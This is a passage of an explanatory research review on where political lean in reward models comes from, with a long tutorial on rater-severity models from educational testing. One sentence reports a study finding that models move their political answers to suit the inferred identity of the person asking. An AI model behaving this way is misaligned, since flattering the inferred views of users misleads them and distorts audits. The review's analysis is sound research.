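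If bases matter this much, reward models from different developers might share a lean because their bases learned from similar text. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in US surveys, and separately with those of participants in PRISM. The closeness of the match depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, the match with participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the best-matched groups were largely the same across models. In the US surveys, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups by closeness of match was 0.67 overall and 0.83 for political parties.

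Similar base models could explain this agreement, but so could overlapping preference data, and three of the seven models came from one project, OpenAssistant. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which does not fit easily with a simple left lean. This match may partly be an artefact of how Elle converts scores into opinion shares. The formula is exponential, so a reward model whose scores hardly differ gives every answer a similar share and looks closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

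### Demonstration data

Developers often build the reward model from a language model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, the example answers it learns to imitate. A political lean in the demonstrations can therefore reach the reward model without coming from raters' comparisons.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for political documents in the publicly released training data of OLMo 3, an open model. They used language models to classify documents in large samples as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

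| Stage of OLMo 3's training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Late pretraining, on more filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Demonstrations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political text is rarer in the fine-tuning data, but far more one-sided. The real ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be even higher, because the classifier identified only 59% of left-leaning articles, compared with 75% of right-leaning ones, in a test on news articles.

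The ratio of 4.46 is only weak evidence of a lean in the preference labels, because a dataset could consist entirely of pairs in which both answers lean left to the same degree. The labels on such pairs can't train a reward model to favour the left.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen and rejected answers in two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, mostly differed in style, such as tone and length, and seldom in the position they took. At many points in training, the researchers asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on demonstrations changed the models' positions quickly. Preference training then changed them less, though the largest shift reported for abortion, immigration and climate change was still 0.27 in the probability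 of a supportive answer.

The choice of demonstrations strongly affected the model's stance. A small Llama model became much more neutral about immigration (up 0.38) after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, it became more supportive (up 0.15). Alpaca's answers are supportive on most topics, so a left lean on immigration found in an audit might partly reflect general agreeableness.

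Bhatia and colleagues also built preference pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was marked as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model barely changed it, although the shifts were larger when the penalty for drifting from the reference model was weaker. Rater ideology can therefore have the most effect when the paired answers differ in slant, so counting such pairs is a sensible first step for anyone who suspects it.

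### AI labels and written guidelines

GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset by scoring answers under detailed instructions on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). One of the three left-leaning reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested came from the UltraFeedback project. An AI rater can also have an ideology weight γ, and if it labels a whole dataset, no other raters offset it. But a lean from this source is not evidence about the politics of human raters.

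AI raters may also place the political centre in a different spot. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three AI judges score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The averages were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 respectively. The judges therefore rated the balanced answer as mildly left, and the right-leaning answer was more than twice as far from it as the left-leaning one. There was only one answer of each kind, so the right-leaning one may simply have been more extreme. If the pattern is general, though, an AI rater instructed to prefer balance would penalise right-leaning answers more than left-leaning ones.

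Guidelines can tilt human labels in the same way, whatever the raters' politics. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the aims of alignment themselves produce a left lean. If so, hiring different raters would change little.

Developers' choices appear to affect a model's political lean, so calling the lean inevitable seems too strong. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with US voters, legislators and judges, and found that xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average. On the voter survey, however, every model they placed was still on the Democratic side. Developers' common aims could explain part of this lean, but so could similar training data. A direct test would have the same raters label the same pairs twice, under two sets of guidelines.

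### When slant and accuracy go together

If the left-leaning answers in a dataset are more accurate on average, raters who care only about accuracy will choose them more often. Suppose the left-leaning answer is 1 point higher on the quality scale in 60 of 100 pairs and 1 point lower in the other 40. A rater with γ = 0 then chooses the left-leaning answer about 55% of the time.

A reward model that can detect accuracy will learn to reward it, which is what the developer wants. But slant may be easier to detect than accuracy. A reward model that could detect only slant would learn a gap of about 0.19 in favour of left-leaning answers, even when those answers were wrong. Replacing the raters with more neutral ones wouldn't help, because the original raters were already neutral.

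This might explain why the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts leaned left, but the results by topic don't fit it well. Accuracy would presumably matter most on topics with a lot of scientific evidence, yet in their regression left-leaning statements had an advantage of about 0.07 on climate change, compared with 0.23 on labour unions, where many disagreements are about values. On taxes and the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively, in which case part of the measured lean would come from the test itself. Having independent fact-checkers and editors match the two sides on accuracy and writing would remove much of this ambiguity.

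### Before and after tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version should show how much of a lean comes from pretraining. Aldahoul and colleagues did this for three model families, using policy questions from large surveys of American voters. They placed the answers on a scale from strongly Democratic (negative) to strongly Republican (positive). On the 2022 survey, two of the three base models were close to the centre and the third, Llama 3.1 70B, was at −1.73. The tuned versions clustered around −2.75, near the average strong Democrat at −3.06. Tuning moved Qwen 3.4 points toward the Democratic end, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0.

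Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern in geopolitics. They gave base and tuned models from seven families descriptions of conflicts between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen was roughly neutral towards China, at −0.15 in log-odds, while the tuned version was at +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Tuning moved the model in the direction one would guess from the developer's country in six of the seven families, but with so few families this could be chance (p = 0.125 for the count alone).

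Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which part of tuning caused the political lean, although their title implies it was human raters. Tuning includes demonstrations, guidelines and safety training as well as preference labels. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's demonstrations had more one-sided political content than any other stage they examined, so demonstrations are at least as plausible a source of the lean as raters.

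Other evidence suggests that some of the lean comes from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues compared OLMo 3's positions on eight policy issues with the positions in its training data. The correlation was already 0.92 for the base model and its main pretraining data, and 0.96 after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The base model leaned in the same directions as the tuned ones, but more weakly. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the positions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also places base models mildly left of centre on average.

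Part of the conflict may come from base models answering at random because they haven't been trained to answer questions. Suppose a base model's learned associations would lead it to give the left-leaning answer 80% of the time, but on four questions out of five it picks at random between two answers. It will then give the left-leaning answer only 56% of the time. Tuning that only taught it to answer consistently would raise this to 80%, and would look like the source of the lean. Aldahoul and colleagues did find that tuning made the models' positions more consistent. But randomness probably doesn't fully explain their results, since their base models mostly gave the same answers when the order of the options was reversed.

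Examining a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal partisan structure that its answers don't show. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Democratic from Republican text. Tam then compared the base and tuned versions on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would...". The base model often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left and sometimes right. The tuned model gave balanced summaries, and its scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range. But the direction was still present in the tuned model, and pushing the model's activity along it could produce partisan text again.

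Tam found that a tuned Llama 3.1 model gave neutral answers, while Aldahoul and colleagues found that a larger tuned Llama 3.1 answered like a strong Democrat. The test format probably explains much of the difference, since a model can give both sides when completing a sentence but not when it must choose "Support" or "Oppose".

Other changes to the test also change the measured lean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire but were centrist and inconsistent when voting on real Swiss referenda. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models that leaned left by default moved well to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. Some of the lean that audits find may therefore come from models adapting their answers to the inferred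 identity of the person asking.

The findings are compatible if pretraining supplies political associations and tuning changes how strongly and consistently they show. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found such a pattern in OLMo 3 with arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. Strong preferences that survived a change of wording were mostly present after pretraining, and rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of prompts by the end of tuning. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. These choices are very different from political ones, and tuning can probably also teach a model new political positions, as it may have done with Qwen on China. The balance between the effects of pretraining and tuning probably varies by model.

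### Crossing bases with rater groups

To isolate the raters' effect, an experimenter could take several base models and several groups of raters and train a reward model for each combination. All the groups would judge the same pairs of responses under the same guidelines. Some studies have varied the raters, as Ali and colleagues did, and others have varied the base model, but this design would vary both in one experiment and measure the political slant of each reward model.

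The experimenter would measure each reward model's lean as its average score for left-leaning answers minus its average for matched right-leaning ones, divided by the standard deviation of its scores, since different reward models use different scales. The lean then splits into parts:

lean = common part + base part + rater part + interaction + noise

The interaction is there because the same labels may shift one base more than another. Here is a hypothetical result, with positive numbers meaning left:

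| Base model | Labels from left-leaning raters | Labels from right-leaning raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Switching from right-leaning to left-leaning raters adds 0.40 to the left lean on every base, so each group shifts the lean 0.20 from the average. An auditor who saw only base A with right-leaning raters would find a left lean of 0.30 and might well blame left-leaning raters, even though the actual raters had reduced the lean.

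The same table also gives estimates for a mixed pool of raters. If 70% of the labels came from left-leaning raters and 30% from right-leaning ones, base A would have a lean of roughly 0.58, compared with about 0.50 for an even split. Correcting for the imbalance would therefore remove only about 0.08 of the lean.

The closest precedent for this design is a study of cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained all four combinations of two base models and two instruction datasets, three times each with different random seeds, and measured 32 such biases. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.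 Both scores are low, so neither factor sorted the models cleanly, and only grouping by base was significantly better than chance on this measure.

Repeated training runs wouldn't be enough to test the effect of rater ideology, because they all reuse the same raters. The experimenter should also split each political group at random and train a reward model on each half, to see how much the lean varies between raters of similar politics. It would help to repeat the experiment with different numbers of labels, since Christian and colleagues found that the base model matters less as the number of labels grows.

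The groups must also be about equally consistent, because noisier labels from one side would leave more of the base model's lean in place. The experiment can include guidelines and AI raters as further conditions, but this requires more training runs.

Only the part of the lean that varies with the raters, including any interaction, can be attributed to differences in their politics. The common part contains anything all rater groups share, along with the effects of the guidelines and any link between slant and accuracy.

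## Rater severity and how educational testing corrects for it

Some raters are harsher than others for reasons unrelated to politics. Exam boards have long struggled with this problem, since two equally good essays can get different marks if one examiner is harsher than the other. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations in 1890. Educational testing now has statistical models that estimate how harsh each examiner is and adjust the marks to compensate. Developers can apply these models to ratings of AI answers, and could build on them to correct for ideology.

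A rater's severity, or how harshly they mark, cancels out when the same rater compares two answers. But some developers collect marks first and then build preference pairs from them. Ali and colleagues did this in their experiment with liberal and conservative raters, and in most of their pairs, different raters probably marked the two answers. A good answer can then lose to a worse one because a harsher rater marked it.

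### Equal essays, unequal marks

Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, studied a German language test for foreigners who want to enter German universities. In April 2002, 1,359 people took the writing section. The 29 raters were experienced teachers who had gone through selection, training and monitoring. Two of them marked each essay on three criteria, and the average mark decided the candidate's level. Here are two of the essays, with severity measured in log-odds and the average rater at zero:

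| Severity of the two raters | Average mark | Level awarded | Adjusted mark | Adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.08 and −1.67 (lenient) | 4.50 | 5 | 4.03 | 4 |
| 0.26 and 2.17 (harsh) | 4.33 | 4 | 4.65 | 5 |

The adjusted mark is the mark expected from a rater of average severity. After adjustment, the two candidates swap levels. Adjustment would have changed the level of 183 candidates (13.5%) in the writing section and 17.1% of candidates in the speaking section.

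Training hadn't made these raters equally severe. The gap between the harshest and the most lenient rater was about a third as wide as the gap between the best and worst candidates. Such differences seem to be common, and *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) also notes that strong rater effects can survive strict quality control.

Rater severity may well be a bigger problem in AI than in educational testing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that testing companies use large pools of trained raters, many of them long-term, while AI developers often hire crowdworkers or experts for temporary projects. In a small pool, a few unusual raters can affect many labels.

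### Severity, centrality, halo and drift

Severity is the best-known rater effect, and Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, writes that researchers generally consider it the most damaging. Other habits can distort marks too:

| Effect | Example with AI answers | How an analyst can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A rater gives 4s where others give 5s | Estimate one number for each rater |
| Centrality | A rater gives almost everything 3, 4 or 5 out of 7 | Let each rater have their own use of the scale |
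| Halo effect | A rater gives elegant answers high marks for accuracy too | Check whether marks on different criteria are suspiciously alike |
| Drift | A rater becomes harsher over a week | Compare the rater's early and late marks |

The standard software adjusts for severity automatically, according to *Rater misbehavior*, a page of the Winsteps manual. Other rater effects take more work to correct, and some are hard to detect. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested a detection method on simulated raters in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*. It worked well for several kinds of drift, but it caught practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when they were very large.

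### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual correction is the many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre developed in the late 1980s from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A "facet" is anything that systematically affects the marks, such as the answer, the question or the rater. The model predicts the log-odds that a rater gives a mark of k instead of the mark just below it:

log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

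- θ is the quality of the answer.
- δ is the difficulty of the item. In an exam the item is a task. In AI data it is usually a criterion, such as accuracy or coherence, and a high δ means that good marks on that criterion are hard to get.
- ρ is the rater's severity.
- τ is the threshold for mark k, or how hard it is to get that mark instead of the one below.

In the simplest case, a rater either approves or rejects an answer. Suppose the answer's quality is 1.0, and the item difficulty and threshold are both zero. A rater with a severity of +0.5 has log-odds of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and approves the answer with probability 0.62. A rater with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 and approves it with probability 0.82. Adding each rater's severity back to their log-odds gives 1.0 in both cases, so the model recovers the same quality from two different approval rates.

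Nobody knows the severities in advance, so the model has to estimate them from answers that both raters judged. With answers like this one, the lenient rater approves and the harsh rater rejects about 31% of the time, and the reverse happens about 11% of the time. The ratio of the unrounded percentages is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is 1, the difference between the two severities. The ratio is the same for answers of any quality, because quality raises or lowers both raters' log-odds equally.

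This calculation gives only the difference between the raters. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero, so any leniency that all the raters share stays in the scores.

Correcting for severity matters for a reward model when preference pairs are built from raters' marks. Suppose the harsh rater marks answer A, which has a quality of 1.0, and the lenient rater marks answer B, which has a quality of 0.5. The harsh rater approves A 62% of the time and the lenient rater approves B 73% of the time, so the raw judgments favour the worse answer. Without an adjustment for severity, a reward model could learn to prefer right-leaning answers because left-leaning ones happened to go to harsher raters more often, even if no rater had any political lean.

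The thresholds matter when there are more than two marks. A scale from 1 to 3 might have thresholds of −1 for a mark of 2 and +1 for a mark of 3. For the same answer of quality 1.0, the harsh rater's average mark would then be 2.21 and the lenient rater's would be 2.57. A rater with zero severity would average 2.40, which is the adjusted mark.

Giving each rater their own thresholds also captures centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, which shows up as widely spaced thresholds. A rater with zero severity would give this answer a 2 about 87% of the time if their thresholds were −3 and +3, compared with 47% if they were −1 and +1.

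### Fit statistics

The model gives an expected mark for each rater on each answer, so an analyst can check how far the actual marks differ from the expected ones. The usual method is to square the difference between the actual and expected marks and divide by the variance the model predicts. If the rater's marks fit the model, the result averages 1.

For example, if a rater has an 82% chance of approving an answer under the model, an approval contributes 0.22 and a rejection contributes 4.5. If the chance is 98%, a rejection contributes 49. A single surprising mark can therefore sharply raise the plain average, called outfit. A second statistic, infit, gives less weight to marks that were nearly certain under the model, so it responds more to a build-up of smaller surprises.

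Values well above 1 mean that a rater is more erratic than the model predicts. Values well below 1 mean that the rater's marks vary too little, which can happen with centrality or a halo effect. Analysts commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, or use a stricter range of 0.7 to 1.3. In the writing section of the German test, no rater had a value above 1.3, and about a quarter had values below 0.7.

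A harsh rater can have perfect fit, since fit depends on consistency rather than agreement with other raters. But a rater who is too harsh on one criterion and too lenient on another can also look acceptable overall. Eckes also examined each combination of a rater and a writing criterion, such as linguistic quality. In 38% of the 87 combinations, the marks differed significantly from the model's predictions, although every rater had passed the looser test of fit.

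A rater's fit is also relative to the other raters, so if nearly all of them make the same mistake, the few who judge correctly may look erratic.

### Linking raters through shared answers

Suppose Ann and Ben judge one set of answers, Carla and Dev judge another, and Ann and Ben give lower marks. Ann and Ben may be harsher, or the answers they judged may be worse. The model fits the marks equally well either way, because adding 1 to both Ann's and Ben's severity and to the quality of every answer they judged leaves all the predicted marks unchanged. Collecting more marks in the same way would not resolve this.

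The solution is to have some raters judge answers from both sets. Not every pair of raters needs to share answers. If Ann shares answers with Ben, and Ben shares answers with Carla, the model can compare Ann with Carla through Ben, although a long chain with few shared answers gives imprecise estimates. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe three to five raters per answer as typical, but warn that this isn't enough if separate groups of raters never overlap. Assigning answers at random also helps, because both sets should then have about the same average quality.

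Many preference datasets lack these links. In PRISM, where no two people judged the same answers, a low score could come from a harsh participant or a bad answer.

At the other extreme, if every rater judges everything, averages need no correction. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams doing creative work with AI, four raters each scored all 148 submissions. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but adjusting for severity left the comparison between teams unchanged because the same four raters had scored every team. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, was close to zero because it counts differences in severity as disagreement. Yet the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they agreed moderately about which teams were better. Discarding the ratings because of the low alpha would have lost useful data.

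### Repeated ratings and the hierarchical rater model

The many-facet model wrongly treats several raters' marks on the same response as separate pieces of evidence about the student. With enough raters, it would therefore appear to measure a student's ability perfectly from a handful of answers.

The same problem can arise when people evaluate a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot answers five prompts. The marks its answers deserve vary from prompt to prompt with a variance of 1, and raters' marks vary around the deserved mark with a variance of 1. The table shows the variance of the chatbot's average mark:

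| Raters per answer | Actual variance | Variance if all marks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The actual variance cannot fall below 0.20, because there are still only five answers. An analyst who treated the marks as independent would be far too confident about the chatbot's general quality.

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, dealt with this by splitting the process into two stages. In the first, the student's ability and the item's difficulty determine an "ideal rating", the mark that an unbiased and perfectly reliable rater would give. In the second, each real rater tries to give that mark and may miss it. If ξ is the ideal rating, the probability that a rater gives mark k is proportional to

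exp( −(k − ξ − φ)² / 2ψ² )

Here φ is the rater's bias and ψ the rater's inconsistency. The sign convention is the opposite of that for ρ, so a negative φ means a harsh rater. All marks for one answer depend on the same ideal rating, so extra raters help establish that rating but cannot replace extra answers.

Patz and colleagues used the model on a Florida mathematics test, for which 38 raters marked the work of 557 pupils. One rater had a bias of about −0.25 and an inconsistency of 0.72. When the ideal rating is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, this rater would give a 2 about 52% of the time, a 1 about 32% of the time and a 3 about 12% of the time. Two other raters would almost always give the ideal rating. The basic many-facet model has no separate term for a rater's inconsistency, although an analyst might notice it in the fit statistics.

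Patz and colleagues also compared the many-facet and hierarchical models on simulated data for 500 students, five items and three raters. The strongest student had a true ability of 6.03. The many-facet model estimated 2.72, with a 95% interval from 1.98 to 3.78. The hierarchical model estimated 3.46, with an interval from 1.89 to 6.12. Neither estimate was close, but only the hierarchical model's interval contained the true value. The comparison favours the hierarchical model because they used it to generate the data. Still, the many-facet model's overconfidence follows from its mathematics, so it doesn't depend on this simulation.

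A developer with a fixed budget is usually better off collecting ratings on more answers than collecting many ratings of each one. In a simulation that Eckes summarises, the number of items had the largest effect on how accurately the hierarchical model measured people, and the number of ratings per response had almost none. But some answers still need several raters, because the model cannot estimate severity without that overlap.

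### OpenAI's summaries, scored again

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to data that OpenAI had collected while using human feedback to train models to summarise text. The data contained 6,312 ratings from fifteen raters, who judged summaries of news articles on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a 7-point scale. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several kinds of language model, human writers and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

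Two or more raters judged 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These figures understate the raters' agreement because most marks were at the top of the scale, which lowers kappa. The raters gave identical accuracy marks 68.5% of the time.

By raw average score, T5 ranked first among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the scores were adjusted for rater severity and centrality (the tendency to use the middle of the scale), two models trained with human feedback moved to the top, above T5 and the human writers. One rater who was both severe and unusually likely to give middle scores had rated summaries from one of those two models.

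Severity may not explain the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so roughly the same raters scored every source. Differences in severity should therefore have mostly cancelled out, as they did in *Too Late to Prune*. A version of the statistical model without rater terms had already moved one of the human-feedback models from third to second among the language models.

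The way Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model may also have contributed. They fitted it separately to each source because they couldn't get usable estimates from a single model of all 19, so a rater could have a different severity for each source. Depending on how each fit set its zero point, low marks for poor summaries might have counted partly as rater severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. The study shows that the choice of rater model can change which system looks best. To test whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate, a new group of raters could each judge summaries from every source, and their averages could be compared with both rankings.

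### From adjusted scores to a classifier

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) went a step further and trained a neural network on the adjusted scores. To build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, they collected comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and had American crowdworkers rate them. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that the released version has 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 people.

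Raters answered ten questions about a comment instead of just deciding whether it was hate speech. The questions ran from mild (whether the comment was negative or disrespectful) to extreme (whether it called for violence or genocide). The fitted difficulties mostly followed this order, from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, which suggests that the questions measured different degrees of the same thing.

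Kennedy and colleagues planned from the start for raters to be linked by shared comments. Each rater got 20 new comments and 6 from a small reference set that covered the whole range from supportive to genocidal. Four raters saw each new comment, and between 500 and 1,200 saw each reference comment. This overlap connected all the raters in a single network, and the reference set ensured that nobody saw only mild comments or only extreme ones.

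They then fitted the many-facet model four times, removing more low-quality raters each time and merging answer options that raters didn't use consistently. The final model gave each comment a hate speech score adjusted for the severity of its raters. In this corpus, a severe rater is less likely than others to call a comment hateful.

In the last step, Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to predict these scores from the text alone. One version predicted the adjusted score directly. The other predicted the answers to the ten questions, with the rater's severity as an extra input, and then converted those answers into a score. The extra input let the network learn that harsh and lenient raters give different answers about the same comment. Both versions had a correlation of about 0.84 with the adjusted scores, compared with 0.66 for Perspective API's toxicity score.

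This shows that a network can learn severity-adjusted scores well, but not how much the adjustment itself helped, since Perspective had different training data and a different target. A better test would be to train the same network once on raw averages and once on adjusted scores, then compare each version's predictions with careful ratings from new raters.

A developer could train a reward model in the same two ways, using helpfulness marks in place of the hate speech questions. The first method would suit a developer who wants one adjusted score per answer. The second would keep the original marks and let the model account for who gave them.

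### What the correction assumes

The many-facet model assumes that all the ratings measure a single construct. If raters mean different things by "helpful", no single quality score can represent all their judgments. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this for the summaries and found that one underlying quality explained the marks on the four criteria reasonably well, although four criteria are too few for a strong test. The assumption may be harder to meet for political answers, because raters could easily disagree about whether a helpful answer on taxes should take a position.

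*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the basic model also assumes every rater is competent. Raters may differ in generosity, but the model treats them all as about equally good at telling strong work from weak work. Newer versions let raters differ in consistency as well. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that even these usually treat a rater's severity as constant, regardless of what the rater is judging or how many judgments they have already made.

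The most important assumption for rater ideology is that a rater's severity stays constant, and it often fails. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate comments from the hate speech corpus and placed the models on the scale set by the human raters. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human did. Their severity also depended on which group a comment targeted, with significant differences in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group.

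A single severity number cannot capture a rater whose severity depends on an answer's political lean. Suppose a rater judges equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning answers, and marks the left-leaning ones half a point too high and the right-leaning ones half a point too low. The rater's average severity is zero, so correcting for it would leave every mark unchanged.

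## Ideology as an interaction between rater and content

When a rater's harshness depends on an answer's political lean, statisticians call the effect an interaction between rater and content. Preference labels can reflect this interaction but not a rater's overall severity, so the standard correction for harsh raters doesn't remove a political tilt from the labels.

### What cancels in a comparison

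Suppose a rater with severity ρ compares two answers of quality θA and θB. Severity lowers both by the same amount, so the gap between them is

(θA − ρ) − (θB − ρ) = θA − θB

Now give the rater an ideology weight γ, so that an answer with slant z is worth θ + γz − ρ to them. The gap becomes

(θA + γzA − ρ) − (θB + γzB − ρ) = (θA − θB) + γ(zA − zB)

Severity drops out again, but the ideological term remains whenever the two answers differ in slant. A developer could estimate every rater's severity perfectly, remove it, and leave the tilt exactly as it was. (Severity doesn't cancel in pairs built from different raters' marks, but removing it there would leave the tilt too.)

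Cattelan (2012) makes the point more generally in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistics of comparisons. Two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

A political party can also have an effect that works like severity. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, asked about 400 American crowdworkers to label 2,050 statements from news articles. For each one, eight people judged whether the writer would agree that global warming is a serious concern. The researchers then fitted a hierarchical model, in which the tendency to answer "agree" is

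η = q + w

where q depends on the statement and w on the rater. Each rater's w comes from a bell curve whose centre depends on characteristics such as party. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other raters to answer "agree". Luo and colleagues had expected this, on the grounds that people who doubt global warming may read a statement as exaggerating the threat.

Party affected the labels slightly, but this model gives Republicans the same shift on every statement, whether it came from Breitbart or the *New York Times*. If the raters had compared two statements and picked the more worried one, the shift would have cancelled. The researchers knew which outlets leaned left or right, so they could have tested for an interaction by adding a party-by-outlet term. The task may also have kept the effect small, because it asked raters what a writer believed rather than which text they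 preferred.

### Quality, slant and consistency

The interaction model for preference labels is

log-odds of choosing A over B = a[(θA − θB) + γ(zA − zB)]

The new term, a, is the rater's consistency. A rater with a high a nearly always picks the answer they value more, and a rater with a = 0 picks at random. Setting a = 1 gives the formula that defined rater ideology at the start.

For example, suppose A is better than B by 0.5 but less left-leaning by 1. This table shows how often six kinds of rater would choose A:

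| Ideology weight | Chooses A, a = 1 | Chooses A, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = +1 (favours the left) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| γ = 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| γ = −1 (favours the right) | 0.82 | 0.95 |

For the rater with γ = +1 and a = 1, A gains 0.5 for quality and loses 1 for slant, so the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, which means this rater usually picks the worse answer. The rater with γ = −1 picks the better answer more often than the neutral rater, but partly because of its slant. If raters were scored by how often they pick the better answer, this rater would look like the most accurate of the three here, but the least accurate on pairs where the better answer leans left.

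γ works as an exchange rate between slant and quality. With γ = +1, one unit of slant is worth one unit of quality, so A would have to be better by 1, not 0.5, before this rater chose it half the time.

If half the raters have γ = +1 and half have γ = −1, with a = 1 for everyone, A wins 60% of the time, compared with 62% in a pool of neutral raters. The pooled result looks almost normal even though every rater is strongly ideological.

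Including a matters because consistency can be mistaken for ideology. On pairs of equal quality that differ in slant by 1, a rater with a = 2 and γ = 0.5 chooses the left-leaning answer 73% of the time, and so does a rater with a = 1 and γ = 1, because these choices depend only on the product of a and γ. The two raters differ on pairs with the same slant and a quality gap of 1, where the first picks the better answer 88% of the time and the second 73%. A dataset of only equal-quality political pairs can't distinguish these raters, so it should also include pairs in which one answer is plainly better.

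The statistical theory for adding such terms already exists. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include other influences on a choice, and lists a judge's subjective predispositions among them. But any term that is constant for a rater must be multiplied by something that differs between the two answers, or it cancels, as severity does.

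### Testing for differential rater functioning

Educational testing has methods for finding this kind of interaction. Differential rater functioning occurs when a rater or group of raters is harsher or more lenient on one kind of content than on another. An exam board might use these methods to check whether some examiners favour one group of candidates. With preference labels, the methods would compare how left- and right-leaning raters judge left- and right-leaning answers.

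Suppose 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning raters judge the same 20 pairs of answers, giving 1,000 labels from each group. Each pair has one left-leaning answer (z = +1) and one right-leaning answer (z = −1). The analyst starts with the main model, here plain Bradley–Terry, which has a quality for each answer but nothing about the raters, so it predicts the same choices for both groups.

The next step is to add an interaction term between rater group and content type, which lets each group give left-leaning answers its own bonus or penalty. Suppose that, over the same 1,000 pairs, left-leaning raters chose the left-leaning answer 600 times and right-leaning raters chose it 480 times. The log-odds are 0.41 and −0.08, so the interaction term, which is the difference between them, is about 0.49. Because both groups judged the same pairs, differences in quality should affect them about equally.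 The slant gap is 2, so at a = 1 the groups' average γ differs by about half the interaction term, or roughly 0.24.

The analyst then tests whether the term could be zero. If all 2,000 labels were independent, the standard error would be 0.09, and the term would be more than five standard errors from zero. But each rater gave 20 labels, and one person's choices tend to be alike. A correlation of 0.1 between a rater's choices raises the standard error to 0.15. The term is then about 3.2 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.002), which is still good evidence of a difference.

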